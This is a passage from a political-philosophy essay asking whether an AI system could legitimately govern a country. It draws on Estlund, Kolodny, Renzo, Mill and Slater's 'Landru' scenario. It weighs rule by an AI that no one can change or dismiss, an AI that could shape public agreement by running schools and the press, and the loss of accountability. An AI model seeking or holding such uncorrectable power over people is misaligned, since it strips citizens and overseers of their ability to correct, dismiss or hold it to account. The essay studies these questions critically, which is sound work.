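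This is more evidence than Estlund asks for, since he allows objections based on biases that nobody can test for or even name. Mulligan suspects that no form of government could meet such a standard. If so, we would have to become anarchists, give up the requirement, or define "reasonable" more strictly. He prefers the stricter definition, which allows a reasonable objection to be false but requires some evidence for it.

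In a reply that Mulligan quotes and rejects, Estlund argues that a voter who loses today under majority rule may win tomorrow, but a law that gives some citizens less voting power places them permanently under the rule of the rest. Estlund thinks this added relation between ruler and ruled needs its own justification, and that people should not stand in it without one. Mulligan answers that citizens already live under agencies whose rules they don't control, and that if power needs justifying, the natural default is no government at all. However, Estlund can accept that all government needs a justification and still say that a permanent division between rulers and ruled needs a further one.

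AI rule would extend that division by permanently subjecting every citizen to a ruler outside the electorate. Estlund's extra burden would disappear only if it applied solely to relations between citizens. In that case, his real concern would be that some citizens rank above others, which is closer to Kolodny's objection than to a concern about justification.

The stricter standards for objections help the case for epistocracy more than the case for AI rule. If someone objected only that the AI might have a hidden bias, Lippert-Rasmussen could reply that voters might have one too. But the objector could answer that voters' biases at least differ from person to person. Mulligan's standard requires some evidence, and the studies finding that most language models lean left would supply it. If developers built systems that passed every test of fairness for decades, however, an objector who had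 to cite evidence might have none left. One who only had to meet Estlund's looser standard could keep objecting indefinitely.

*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* offers epistocrats a way round the requirement by arguing that reducing the power of ignorant people is not open to qualified rejection in the way that raising the power of experts is. People can more easily agree that a voter who can't name any of the candidates is ignorant than agree on who is wise. But voting power is relative, so if an exam excludes 200 of 1,000 voters, each remaining voter's share of the votes rises from 1/1,000 to 1/800. The proposal would not help justify AI rule in any case, because a government would have to treat every citizen as too ignorant to vote.

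In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan accepts that epistocracy seems to fail the requirement but argues that universal suffrage is more unjust, because it subjects people to incompetent rule. Mulligan reports that Brennan later argued that epistocracy can meet the requirement and democracy can't. The earlier position is easier to adapt to AI rule, because it allows a failure to meet the requirement to be weighed against other injustices. But a defender of AI rule would have to show that removing every voter is less unjust than milder remedies for incompetence, including Brennan's own.

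### Could anyone reasonably deny that the AI knows best?

Estlund's ban covers comparisons of "normative political wisdom", meaning wisdom about what a polity ought to do. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that people may still compare citizens' knowledge of facts, and even call some citizens wiser overall because of that knowledge. An AI system's factual knowledge and normative wisdom could be at very different levels.

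Suppose an AI system has predicted every budget's effects on jobs, prices and hospital waiting times for 30 years, and has done better each year than any human forecaster. Anyone can compare the predictions with what happened. Denying that the AI was the better forecaster would be like denying that chess programs beat grandmasters, and it's hard to see how such a denial could count as qualified.

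Suppose the AI decides to raise the retirement age from 65 to 67. It predicts that the savings will pay for treatments that prevent 3,000 deaths a year, and that 400,000 people will have to spend two more years in jobs that hurt their backs. Everyone might accept both predictions and still disagree about the decision. The AI's record as a forecaster can't settle this disagreement, because nothing that happens afterwards will reveal how many years of painful work are worth one life. A bricklayer who thinks the AI has undervalued his last working years has a qualified objection if anyone does.

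A defender of AI rule might try to avoid this by letting citizens decide how to weigh lives against working years. That might be a good system, but it would not be AI rule, because citizens would settle the most contested part of the question and the AI would only work out how to get what they wanted.

A more promising defence may be that the AI is no worse than citizens at judging values and much better at judging facts. If so, it would make better decisions overall, and its defenders would not have to call it a moral expert. But this defence still compares the AI's moral judgement with that of citizens. In a country divided between socialists and libertarians, both groups could reasonably think the AI's values worse than their own, and retraining it could not satisfy both.

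If people who opposed the AI's decisions usually changed their minds after living with them, as many people have about laws against smoking in restaurants, this would also be some evidence of good moral judgement. But people get used to bad laws too, and an AI that ran the schools and regulated the press could itself cause people to agree with its decisions.

### What if most people wanted it?

In a 2019 IE University survey, 25 percent of Europeans polled favoured letting algorithms run their countries, according to *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (2020). In the university's 2021 survey, which Lechterman cites, 51 percent supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since someone might welcome a few artificial legislators without wanting algorithms to run the country. Both surveys also took place before ChatGPT was released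 in late 2022, so most respondents had little experience of systems that could discuss politics with them, and the results are best read as a record of opinion at the time.

Support for AI rule from 90 percent of people today would not satisfy Estlund's requirement, which concerns what qualified points of view could accept. One qualified objection from the remaining 10 percent would defeat the proposal. The supporters' reasons also matter. Some may simply be disgusted with their politicians, which gives their neighbours no reason to accept an AI ruler. Low support would not show that a system fails the test either. In Lippert-Rasmussen's Nazi country, almost everyone rejects rule by the decent minority, but their rejection doesn't count.

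Surveys could still provide useful evidence. If nearly everybody accepted an AI's authority after hearing the best arguments on both sides, few qualified objections would probably remain. The 2021 survey found far less acceptance than that, since about half of Europeans did not support replacing even some politicians.

### Standing below someone else

Relational equality is the ideal of a society in which no person stands above another. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that this ideal explains much of what people value in democracy and the rule of law, and much of what they dislike about corruption and paternalism. He doesn't think freedom and a fair distribution of goods can explain all of it.

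Social hierarchy, on his account, consists of inequalities in power, authority or regard, and doesn't require anyone to give orders. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, imagines a society where some drivers give lifts to hitchhikers, but because of prejudice nobody stops for black people. Drivers don't interfere with black hitchhikers' choices by refusing them lifts, but white people still have a power that black people lack. Similarly, under plural voting, a neighbour with three votes can't tell a woman with one vote what to do, but he has more say than she does over the laws that bind them both. Li (2022) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that people's equal moral standing is an important reason to give them equal votes.

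The philosopher Thomas Christiano adds, in Rost's summary, that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Equal treatment is easy to recognise under "one person, one vote". If graduates had three votes each, they might still weigh everyone's interests equally, but other citizens would have no good way to tell.

Brennan replies that unequal votes need not express contempt. A country might adopt a voter exam only because it expects better laws, just as it licenses pilots without looking down on their passengers. Estlund rejects Mill's plan for other reasons, but he also thinks the insult to people with fewer votes is an inadequate objection to it. Lechterman describes a version of the egalitarian argument in which unequal power sends the message that some people are "inherently wiser or worthier of consideration". Brennan's reply works fairly well against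 this version, because an exam that anyone can retake implies nothing about what people are inherently like.

The analogy with pilot licensing works less well against Kolodny, who objects to unequal power as well as unequal regard. A pilot's licence gives her control of an aeroplane for a few hours, but no say over how her passengers live. Good intentions may not prevent unequal regard. Kolodny imagines a law that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on white people than on black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Black people are no less safe, but the law still gives them a lower status. If most of the people who failed a voter exam were poor, the exam might lower their status in the same way, whatever its designers intended.

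### A ruler with no place in society

Lechterman uses the artificial sovereign to test philosophers' reasons for valuing democracy. If they value it only for its results, he argues, they must accept that we would be morally obliged to hand power to a sufficiently good AI. He also doubts that valuing democracy as part of social equality would give us a reason to resist if no person gained a higher rank. The AI would not be a human being, would have no ongoing social relations with citizens, and would not expect special treatment as a perk of power.

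Kolodny's own view seems to support this challenge. He writes that only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority and superiority to each other. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) draw on his earlier argument that dead legislators, whose laws still affect how we live, are not our social superiors because we have no ongoing relations with them. Sparks and Jayaram say the same of automated systems, and conclude that people who care about social equality have strong reasons to let machines enforce and apply the law.

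Their conclusion doesn't extend easily to a machine that makes the law. They favour automation because it removes human discretion. A police officer who may search anyone he finds suspicious has power over every passer-by, whereas a camera that fines every speeding driver has no discretion. A lawmaking machine would have more discretion than any police officer, since it would decide what the laws should be.

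In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) concedes to Kolodny that domination and subordination matter only when their victims are natural persons. Pettit is a republican philosopher, for whom freedom means that nobody has uncontrolled power over you. His concession does not give Lechterman further support, because Lechterman needs the stronger claim that only a natural person can be the superior. Pettit limits only who can suffer the wrong, and the people living under an AI would all be natural persons.

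### The people behind the machine

Suppose a country of ten million people lets an AI make its laws, and a team of 40 engineers can retrain it. Each engineer has power over the law that no other citizen has, even if none of them ever uses it. On Kolodny's account, this is unequal power over others, because the engineers have a greater opportunity than other citizens to influence the arrangements that shape everyone's lives. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) likewise treats any power that some people have over others as in tension with relational equality, although that power may be justified. The tension is greatest when the people in charge also choose the goals. *Lecture I* (2024) describes a case in which one person decides what counts as a good end, and the others disagree but can neither influence him nor hold him to account. It concludes that this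 defeats relational equality.

Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection that automated systems are only tools of human power. They reply that even biased general rules are better than an official's whims, because people at least know where they stand and don't have to win anyone's favour. They add that a system could avoid passing on its makers' will if the people's representatives, or someone they appoint, put it in place, if citizens could contest its decisions, and if it considered only factors that everyone could accept. A bank's algorithm for approving loans might meet none of these conditions. The first condition makes their defence of automation depend on electoral democracy. An AI that had replaced voters would have trouble meeting that condition, because without elections there would soon be no representatives whom the people had chosen.

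A country could try to prevent anyone from gaining this power by changing who controls the system.

| Who can change the AI | Does anyone stand above other citizens? | Who has the last word? |
|---|---|---|
| A company or ministry | Yes, the people who direct it | The people who direct it |
| All citizens, by equal votes | No | Citizens |
| Nobody | No | The AI |

Only the last arrangement, in which nobody can change the AI, is AI rule without human superiors. If all citizens can change the AI by voting, their votes still determine what it does. When nobody can change it, no engineer or minister has special power over it, but nobody can correct it. Inherited laws are more acceptable than such an AI partly because living people can repeal them. Lechterman's challenge therefore applies only to a machine that people have permanently given up trying to control, and few governments would take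 the risk of building one.

### Is equal powerlessness a kind of equality?

If a country did build such a machine, citizens would have equal influence over the law because none of them would have any. Wodak, in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, quotes the philosopher Harry Brighouse on a "beneficent dictatorship" in which everyone is equally wealthy. Brighouse thinks it still treats people with little or no political influence unequally. This is convincing when the dictator is a person, because he has influence and nobody else does, but under a machine no person would have more influence than any other.

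Giving nobody a say is sometimes fair. Sparks and Jayaram explain that Kolodny distinguishes procedures that give people an equal say from those that give nobody a say, such as a lottery. A lottery might be the right way to choose conscripts, and a vote the right way to choose a president. If equality were all that mattered, a lottery would usually be better than a vote, because an interest group can capture an election and gain more power than everyone else. But hardly anyone would choose presidents by lottery for that reason, so people must value having a say as well as having an equal one.

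The main complaint against rule by a machine that nobody controls is that citizens, though treated equally, no longer govern themselves. Lechterman discusses this complaint separately from social equality. He suggests that people might feel alienated from a world they had no part in making, even if its laws served their interests. He admits that it is unclear how much this alienation matters, and that many people might accept it in exchange for a large reduction in injustice.

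Citizens who were equally powerless over the AI might still be unequal under its laws. Kolodny points out that a social structure can give some people more power than others even if nobody has any influence over it. For example, an AI might allow landlords to evict tenants without giving a reason because it concluded that this would make housing cheaper. Landlords would have had no more say in this law than tenants, but it would give them more power over their tenants.

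Sparks and Jayaram end by doubting their own argument, suggesting that equality may require good relationships as well as the absence of superiors. In a caste system, the upper castes may judge the lower, but it would be out of place for the lower to blame the upper. Citizens of a democracy can blame the officials who make decisions about them, and can expect them to feel it. Citizens can criticise an automated system, but it makes no sense to resent one. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure whether criticism is enough. A marriage in which neither partner could be hurt by the other's anger would lack something important, but fellow citizens don't need to be as close as spouses.

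### If the AI were a person

Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for an advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, though they regard the possibility as remote. Such a ruler would be much more like a king than a speed camera, because citizens could resent it and it could look down on them.

Kolodny's restriction to natural individuals would exclude an AI with interests and a point of view of its own only if "natural" means "not made by people". He contrasts natural individuals with collectives and artificial persons. A company can be someone's social superior only through the people who run it, but such an AI would not be a group of people. If someone created a human being in a laboratory and made him emperor, his origin would not make his subjects any less inferior to him.

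Lechterman would presumably reply that the AI still wouldn't live among us. But rulers can be superior at a distance. Queen Victoria never visited India, and hardly any of her subjects there ever met her. The comparison is imperfect because British officials did live in India and enjoyed the privileges of rank. But if she had ruled just as absolutely by letter, through Indian clerks with no privileges, it would still be odd to call Indians her equals.

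An AI might also dominate people without being a person. On Pettit's account, as Sparks and Jayaram describe it, a dominator must be an agent that can interfere intentionally and arbitrarily in someone's choices. A kind slave owner dominates his slaves even if he never interferes with them, because he could. Rost applies this to AI and argues that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would dominate citizens who had no effective control over it. A speed camera is not such an agent, but Lechterman's artificial sovereign may well be, whether or not it has feelings, because it considers what justice requires and acts on its own conclusions.

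This makes it harder to defend AI rule against both objections at once. The less the AI resembles an agent, the easier it is to deny that anyone is subordinate to it. But people who want to trust it with questions of justice tend to describe a system that understands reasons and forms judgements. A system might do both without a will, though nobody knows whether judgement of that quality can exist without one.

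Christiano's demand for visible equality avoids this uncertainty, because it doesn't depend on what kind of thing the ruler is. Suppose the AI closes the maternity ward in one town and keeps a similar ward open in another. It may have given the two towns' interests equal weight, but Rost warns that if it is far more intelligent than the people it governs, they may be unable to tell. The government could publish figures on how each town fares, but these might differ without bias or match despite it. In this respect, AI rule could be worse than epistocracy, because a citizen who fails a voter exam at least knows that she has less power than her neighbour and can read the questions.

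## Does something outside the polity have the standing to rule it?

A neurologist who knows that a child needs surgery still has no right to operate against the parent's wishes. In politics, the closest parallel is a foreign government that runs a country better than the country's own people would. Like an AI ruler, it comes from outside the polity, and we can suppose it is competent and kind. If it would still wrong the people it ruled, competence and good will are not enough to give a ruler standing.

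### Foreign rule without the atrocities

Colonial governments were plainly wrong to murder, enslave and rob the people they ruled. Renzo (2019) argues in *Why Colonialism is Wrong* that a colonial government that did none of this would still be wrong, just as slavery is wrong however kind the master is.

Renzo compares a country to a marriage. He and his wife have an interest in deciding together how to raise their children. A stranger who forced a decision on them would wrong them both, even if one of them had wanted that decision. Renzo thinks citizens have a similar interest in deciding together how to run their country. They don't have to agree about policy or have consented to being members. But they must keep their institutions going, for instance by voting and paying taxes, and understand that they are doing this together. If they do, a foreign power that takes over their decisions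 wrongs them even when it decides well. Renzo limits this claim to communities that are reasonably just.

Another explanation, from the political theorist Lea Ypi, is that colonisers force people into a political association without their consent. Critics reply that most French citizens never consented to the French government either. Renzo suggests changing "without their consent" to "against their will", since most French people support their institutions and most Algerians rejected French rule. He still doesn't think this captures what is special about colonialism, because it also describes Russia's annexation of Crimea.

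The two explanations lead to different conclusions if nearly everyone welcomes an AI ruler. Hardly anyone would then live under it against their will, but citizens would no longer be making their laws together.

In *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, Weltman (2024) denies that foreign rule is wrong in itself. He thinks colonialism was wrong because of its effects, which were so terrible that no actual colonial project was just. But he imagines exceptions. In one, climate change makes a former British colony uninhabitable, Britain refuses to let the colony's people immigrate, and they peacefully seize the Isle of Wight. In another, an international coalition intervenes in the United States to stop a genocide.

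These examples suggest that a people's claim to rule itself can give way to an urgent need, but neither shows that outsiders may take over a tolerably governed country just because they would govern it better. The islanders need somewhere to live, and do not claim to be better at governing the Isle of Wight than the people already there. The coalition would have little reason to stay once the genocide was over and the country could govern itself.

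Steingrüber and Baum find the same two kinds of objection to letting experts choose the values of AI systems. The experts might produce worse results, or it might be wrong for them to impose their values whatever the results. The second kind is hard to test on colonial rule because nobody has ever seen a harmless example. People who think they object to benevolent foreign rule may be picturing the harmful colonial rule that actually existed.

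### Mill's defence of British rule in India

Mill worked for about half his life for the East India Company, which governed much of India, and he defended British rule there. According to *Tolerant Imperialism* (Tunick 2006), he thought the only proper justification for that rule was that it improved the people under it. In his view, Britain had to help them make the "transition to a higher stage of improvement", and rulers who did not even approach this ideal were failing in a grave moral duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of argument the "civilizing mission", in which a temporary period of foreign rule prepares a society to govern itself.

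Mill used "civilisation" mainly to mean the rule of law and the ability to cooperate on large projects. Tunick argues that Mill did not want to turn Indians into Englishmen and expected their rulers to respect their rights. Critics such as Bhikhu Parekh and Uday Mehta think Mill mistook the values of his own society for universal ones. Mehta adds that Mill treated Indians like children.

Mill's defence is hard to reconcile with his argument that everyone with a direct interest in a joint concern has a claim to a voice in it, since Indians had a direct interest in how India was governed. For Mill, then, the claim to a voice must depend on reaching some level of development, and somebody has to judge who has reached it. In India, the British rulers made that judgement, and they would lose power if they decided that Indians had reached it.

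British rule also fell far short of Mill's standard. Tunick cites historians who found that the Company's rice monopolies contributed to the famine of 1770, which killed a third of Bengal's population. Mill knew that many investors wanted only to enrich themselves. His justification depended on good rulers, so it did not help the people of Bengal, who could not vote the Company out when it ruled badly.

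Mill's defence of British rule in India depends on whether a people has reached a certain level, not on whether someone else has better judgement. A country that keeps its laws and cooperates has already reached that level. If better judgement alone were enough, an AI system with better judgement than the British could rule Britain. Mill's defence might justify an AI system governing a collapsed state for ten years while it trained new judges and civil servants, but not ruling permanently because people would never catch up with it. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill also rejects the idea that a good despot would be the best ruler, because people who have no part in public decisions stop using the abilities those decisions require.

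### Landru and the assistant

Foreign powers usually take over by force, whereas citizens might choose an AI ruler themselves. Slater describes how this could happen, starting with "lottocracy", which the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposed as an alternative to elected parliaments. Each policy area, such as agriculture or tax, would have its own legislature of about 300 randomly chosen citizens. They would consult experts and serve three-year terms, with a third of them replaced every year.

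Guerrero thinks this system could be more responsive, meaning that laws would follow the public's views more closely, and could produce better laws. One reason is that it is hardly worth bribing someone who has a small say over one subject for three years. Critics reply that lobbyists could influence the experts instead, but Slater assumes for the sake of argument that Guerrero is right.

Slater then imagines an AI system called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*, that designs laws using data about the whole population. Its proposals are so good that politicians start to adopt them unchanged. Eventually a politician ignores Landru's advice, with bad results, and the public is outraged. The country holds a referendum and decides to let Landru make all policy from then on. Landru continues to follow people's wishes and values, gives everyone's views equal weight, and can change a policy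 as soon as opinion shifts, without waiting for an election. If lottocracy is justified by its results, Landru seems to be justified too:

1. Responsiveness and good governance should determine how a country makes its laws.
2. Landru would be better at both than elected politicians or randomly chosen citizens.
3. So a country that could build Landru ought to use it.

Slater accepts the second premise but rejects the first, which he admits oversimplifies Guerrero's view. He thinks it leaves out authorization, an act by which a group makes a decision its own rather than just receiving one it would have liked.

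Suppose an assistant orders new office furniture without asking. His employer can reasonably feel wronged, even if she would have told him to order the same furniture a week later. If she had already told him to make important decisions for her, he would not wrong her by ordering it, but Slater thinks she might still feel that something is missing because she did not make the decision herself. Many employers would be glad to have one less thing to do. The example is more convincing if the assistant decides to close the business, and Slater's claim is only about important decisions.

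Slater thinks these decisions matter because of autonomy. He adopts the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that autonomous people decide what is valuable and live by that decision, in a way that makes them responsible for how their lives go. Their own choices must shape their lives, and they must be liable for the consequences. Slater extends this to groups. People already talk as if groups make choices, as when they say the United Kingdom voted the Conservatives out in 2024. If Landru made every law, a country's laws would no longer be its own doing, even if it would have chosen the same ones.

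Slater concludes that authorization must be regular, because autonomy belongs to a life as a whole rather than to a single choice. It must also be informed, because people cannot be responsible for decisions they know nothing about. Landru would have to give reasons that at least some people could understand and explain to everyone else. If nobody could follow its reasoning, the public could not authorize its laws, even if people liked them.

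Landru could still draft the laws, as long as the public heard the reasons for them and then had a say, perhaps by voting. Slater compares this to Ireland, where a citizens' assembly set the question for a referendum on abortion. But if its proposals went to a public vote, Landru would be an adviser and no longer a ruler.

Stone and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, reach a similar conclusion about automated decision systems in general. They find that writers often confuse who is entitled to make decisions with whether the decisions are accurate, expert, efficient, fair or accepted by the public. They consider democratic authorisation a more promising basis for this entitlement than consent or public reason, but still see difficulties with it.

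### Could one referendum authorize everything?

Landru comes to power in a referendum, so a defender could say that the public has authorized whatever Landru does afterwards. Slater considers a country that votes every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. Someone who was 17 at the first vote would be 67 before she could take part in the next one. Slater thinks that people must have more than an occasional say, though he does not specify exactly how often they would need to vote.

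People already live under constitutions that others approved long before they were born, but they can usually amend those constitutions, and they elect the governments that make most of the laws. After Landru's referendum, they could do neither. Existing democracies also fall short of Slater's standard because most voters know little about the laws their representatives pass. He allows that the public may sometimes need to indicate only a general direction. But if voters can authorize a parliament whose laws they never read, it is hard to see why they could not authorize Landru for four years at a time.

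That would make revocability very important. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorization among rough equals. If people came to think of an AI system as superintelligent, their authorization could become unconditional in practice, even if the law still let them withdraw it. The same would happen if, after thirty years of Landru, no human official knew how to draw up a budget, because voters could dismiss Landru but would have nobody to replace it.

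Citizens would hold ultimate power if they could dismiss Landru at any time and had human officials ready to take over. Landru would then be more like an elected government than an artificial sovereign. If citizens could vote on its rule only once every fifty years, it would be an artificial sovereign for nearly all of that time.

Even if people could easily dismiss an AI ruler, they would not have everything Slater wants for them. An employer who can fire her assistant at any time still did not choose the furniture that the assistant picked out. The right to dismiss an AI ruler can explain why it is allowed to decide, but the decisions become the public's own only if the public takes part in making them.

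### What a people can take credit for

Donahue defines epistocracy more broadly than Brennan does, as rule by whoever is more likely to make correct decisions. His definition includes rule by an AI system that makes better decisions than any human or group of humans. He thinks this form of epistocracy avoids the most popular objections, so he uses it to test whether anything else is wrong with epistocracy.

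He finds that any epistocracy gives a people too little chance to build a moral record of its own. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection and considers it a new reason to value democracy. He also thinks it should guide how societies use digital technology in politics, however good that technology becomes at identifying correct decisions.

The objection also applies to human epistocracy, so it does not by itself show that AI rule is worse. British history suggests one difference between the two. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, women and most men could not vote, but people without votes had helped bring this about by signing petitions and refusing to buy sugar grown by slaves. They can share the credit with the voters and politicians they persuaded. So a people can achieve something together under restricted suffrage, though excluded citizens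 have fewer ways to contribute.

An AI ruler that already knew slavery was wrong would have abolished it before anybody signed a petition. If a campaign changed the AI's mind, the campaigners could take credit for persuading it, but no member of the polity would have made the law. AI rule therefore differs in kind from human epistocracy in lawmaking. For a people's moral record as a whole, the difference is one of degree, because citizens could still take in refugees or care for their elderly neighbours.

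A people that can achieve things can also do terrible things. Britain's record includes centuries of slave trading as well as abolition. Under a good AI ruler, a people might have less to be proud of but also much less to be ashamed of, which is not obviously a bad exchange.

### Living in a world that an AI made

Citizens might also feel alienated under AI rule because they could not see the society around them as their own. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Stilz bases her account of what was wrong with colonial rule on a similar concern. She argues that people have "maker" interests in taking part in shared political projects they value. A colonial government could give its subjects fair courts and good roads and still leave those interests unmet. Citizens don't have to agree about every law, as long as they broadly want to share their institutions and support them.

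Stilz thinks a group's long-term alienation may justify redrawing political boundaries, for example to give Scotland or Quebec more independence. That remedy would seldom help people who rejected an AI ruler, because they would probably live all over the country, among neighbours who supported it.

People can feel at home in a society they did not make. Nobody chose the language they grew up speaking, and most people live in towns whose streets were laid out before they were born. A reader commenting on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that the vast majority of people are already alienated from political power but may still have control over their own lives. The reader adds that they might even be freer under a benevolent emperor than they are now.

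This is plausible for everyday life, since most people probably care more about choosing their work and their spouse than about writing the tax code. But people with little influence today can form unions or parties, which have sometimes changed the law, whereas people ruled by an AI could only hope to persuade it.

In *Critical Inquiry of Anna Stilz's Account of Decolonization*, Chan doubts that it is valuable in itself for people to affirm their institutions. One worry is that immoral acts would then be valuable too. For example, the white citizens of a segregated state might be proud of segregation, but their pride would not make it any better. Chan also suggests that people may value self-government for its results rather than for its own sake. If so, alienation would matter only because of its effects, such as unhappiness or distrust, and an AI ruler could treat it as one more problem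 to solve, perhaps by letting each town design its own parks and schools.

### Do voters really rule themselves?

Renzo and Slater both assume that a democratic people governs itself. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, doubts that this makes individual citizens self-governing. Many theorists have tried to show that a proper democracy never rules people against their will. He calls this a search for the "Holy Grail" and doesn't expect it to succeed. A woman who votes against a new tax still has to pay it because other people wanted it. Even if a nation were a single agent that ruled itself, its members would still be ruled by something other than themselves.

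Rousseau held that the general will is part of every citizen's own will, so people who obey laws that match it remain free because they are obeying themselves. Estlund points out that, on this theory, voting is merely a reliable way to discover the general will. If an oracle could discover it more reliably, people who lived under the oracle's laws would be just as free. So Rousseau's theory of freedom gives no reason to prefer voters to an AI system that was better at discovering the general will.

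Estlund thinks democracy instead offers "symmetrical subjection", in which nobody has a legal power over others that those others don't also have over them. This symmetry is lost if some people have more power over the laws than others, or if some don't have to obey them. For example, if a colonial official had one vote in a colony's elections, like everyone else, but didn't have to obey its laws, he would have a power over its people that they didn't have over him.

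If an AI system can hold power over people at all, an artificial sovereign would fail in both ways, since it would have all the power over the law and would not live under it. An AI system with one vote among ten million would fail only by not living under the law, and citizens would have little to complain about. The amount of power an outsider has therefore seems to matter, as well as whether it lives under the laws it helps make.

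Slater could accept most of this. A choir member who votes for Brahms still takes part in the choir's decision to sing Verdi, and she has a larger share in that decision than if a machine had chosen the programme. Estlund's doubts make her share look smaller and less like freedom, but they don't make it worthless.

### How much better would an AI have to be?

Estlund also asks why people should keep equal power if unequal power would lead to much more justice. He compares epistocracy with paternalism, which he defines broadly as interfering with people's choices to prevent mistakes. Adults may sometimes interfere with a child's choices because the child is not competent to make them and the mistakes would be serious. But being wiser than another competent adult does not entitle someone to run that adult's life. By the same reasoning, an AI system would not gain the right to rule competent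 citizens just by being far more intelligent than they are.

However, the comparison protects voters less than it protects people making private choices, because someone who votes badly helps to impose the results on everyone else, while eating badly mainly harms the eater. Democracies already withhold the vote from children, and Estlund thinks defenders of democracy must explain why the required competence should not be much higher. They might say that equality matters more than better decisions, or that democracies decide well enough for the difference to be small. Estlund doesn't claim that these answers fail.

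Sometimes the difference might be very large. Suppose voters keep a minority out of public hospitals, 5,000 of its members die every year as a result, and an AI ruler would admit the minority. Renzo's claim on behalf of self-governing communities would not protect this community, because it is not reasonably just. It would also be hard to tell a sick child who belongs to the minority that the majority's interest in writing its own laws matters more than her treatment.

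But the gain from AI rule should be measured against the best arrangement in which citizens keep the final say. Suppose an AI system drafts 200 laws a year, and the public hears the reasons for them and rejects ten, six of them wrongly. Without the public's vote, those six good laws would pass, but so would the four that the public was right to reject. If opening the hospitals is one of the six, the gain could be enormous. Even then, it would justify overruling voters only on hospitals, as constitutional courts sometimes overrule them to protect a minority, and voters could keep their say over taxes, schools and everything else.

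## How could AI rulers be held to account?

Voters never have to defend their choices, even those based on a rumour, and under a secret ballot nobody can punish them for how they vote. Mill thought voters held the vote in trust for the public and should cast it openly, so that others could criticise how they used it. But modern democracies leave the final decision to millions of people who answer to nobody, so an AI system that answered to nobody might seem no worse.

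AI systems might seem easier to hold to account than human voters. Secret ballots protect voters from bribes and from retaliation by landlords and employers. An AI system has no landlord or employer who could punish it, so a country could publish every choice it made.

Officials ultimately answer to voters. A tax inspector answers to a minister, the minister to parliament, and parliament to the voters. The chain has to end somewhere, since any body that supervised the voters would need a supervisor of its own. It makes sense to end it with the voters because they have to live under whatever government they choose. If an AI system replaced them, officials would answer to an AI that answered to nobody. A human epistocracy shrinks the electorate or gives some votes more weight, but citizens can still dismiss the government.

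### Who would the AI answer to?

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Parliaments, courts, audit offices and journalists can all serve as forums. A forum need not have appointed the actor. A court, for example, can judge a minister it did not choose.

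| | Plural voting | Restricted suffrage | AI rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Elected officials | Elected officials | The AI system |
| Forum | All citizens, some with extra votes | Citizens who pass the exam | None with power over the AI |
| Explanation | Officials have to persuade everyone, and some people more than others | Officials have to persuade only people who passed | The AI may explain itself, but nobody can insist |
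| Judgement | An election open to all | An election open to some | Public opinion |
| Consequences | Loss of office | Loss of office | None that citizens can impose by voting |

Plural voting leaves every part of accountability in place and changes only how much each citizen's judgement counts. Restricted suffrage does more damage. Citizens who fail the voting exam can still complain to newspapers and go to court, but if a government neglects them, they have to hope that those who passed will punish it. Those who passed also gain power over those who failed, and because the ballot is secret, they never have to justify how they use it.

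An AI ruler might be very good at things that people often confuse with accountability. It could publish all its records, but Bovens points out that openness is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine what a government publishes. It could consult the public before each decision, but accountability comes afterwards, when someone asks whether the decision was justified. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. An AI that patiently answered every citizen's questions and admitted its mistakes would have the virtue but lack the mechanism, because it could stop answering whenever it judged that doing so was a waste of time.

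Bovens traces the idea of accountability to 1085, when William I required England's property holders to give him a count of what they owned. Subjects had to account to the king, and people came to expect rulers to account to them only much later. An AI ruler that governed by collecting everyone's data could bring back the earlier arrangement.

A country could create a new forum by choosing 200 citizens at random each year to question the AI and giving them the power to dismiss it. This might work well, but the AI would rule only as long as the panel allowed. The country would have replaced its electorate with a much smaller one, as in López-Guerra's lottery. If the panel could only give advice, the AI would face no consequences.

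A second AI system could inspect the first and understand its reasoning better than any citizen. But Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. The inspector would also have nobody to answer to. The podestà of a medieval city faced an audit before he could leave, which was somewhat effective because the auditors did not depend on him for their positions.

### Does a ruler have to be understandable?

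A forum can only judge an explanation that it understands. Danaher made this the basis of a general argument against government by algorithm in 2016. He set aside the familiar complaint that governments collect people's data in secret and asked whether people could understand the decisions that result:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
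2. The more a government relies on algorithms, the less people can do either.
3. So relying on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of its decisions.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. People used to shelve books with books and furniture with furniture. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room, which wastes less space and speeds up orders, but workers can no longer find anything without the software's directions. They know why the system exists and roughly how it works, but they still depend on it completely. Danaher fears that governments could drift into the same position by adopting one useful system after another.

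Danaher considers whether a rough understanding might be enough, such as knowing that an algorithm picks out likely tax evaders but not how. He thinks this fails to treat people as moral equals, because they need to be able to examine and challenge the factors that lead the state to pick them out. The systems could in principle be made easier to follow, but companies and governments want to keep them secret, systems that learn from data often can't show why they produced a result, and each new program depends on many older ones.

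The argument also applies to human epistocracy, since experts may know more than they can put into words. Danaher thinks the problem is probably worse with algorithms, but he doesn't recommend getting rid of them, partly because they might help an understaffed tax agency collect much more money.

Chomanski (2022) thinks the first premise is too strong. He says instead that if people cannot understand a decision or take an informed part in it, that is a reason to think it less legitimate, but a government may be able to outweigh that reason. On this view, legitimacy comes in degrees, as understanding does.

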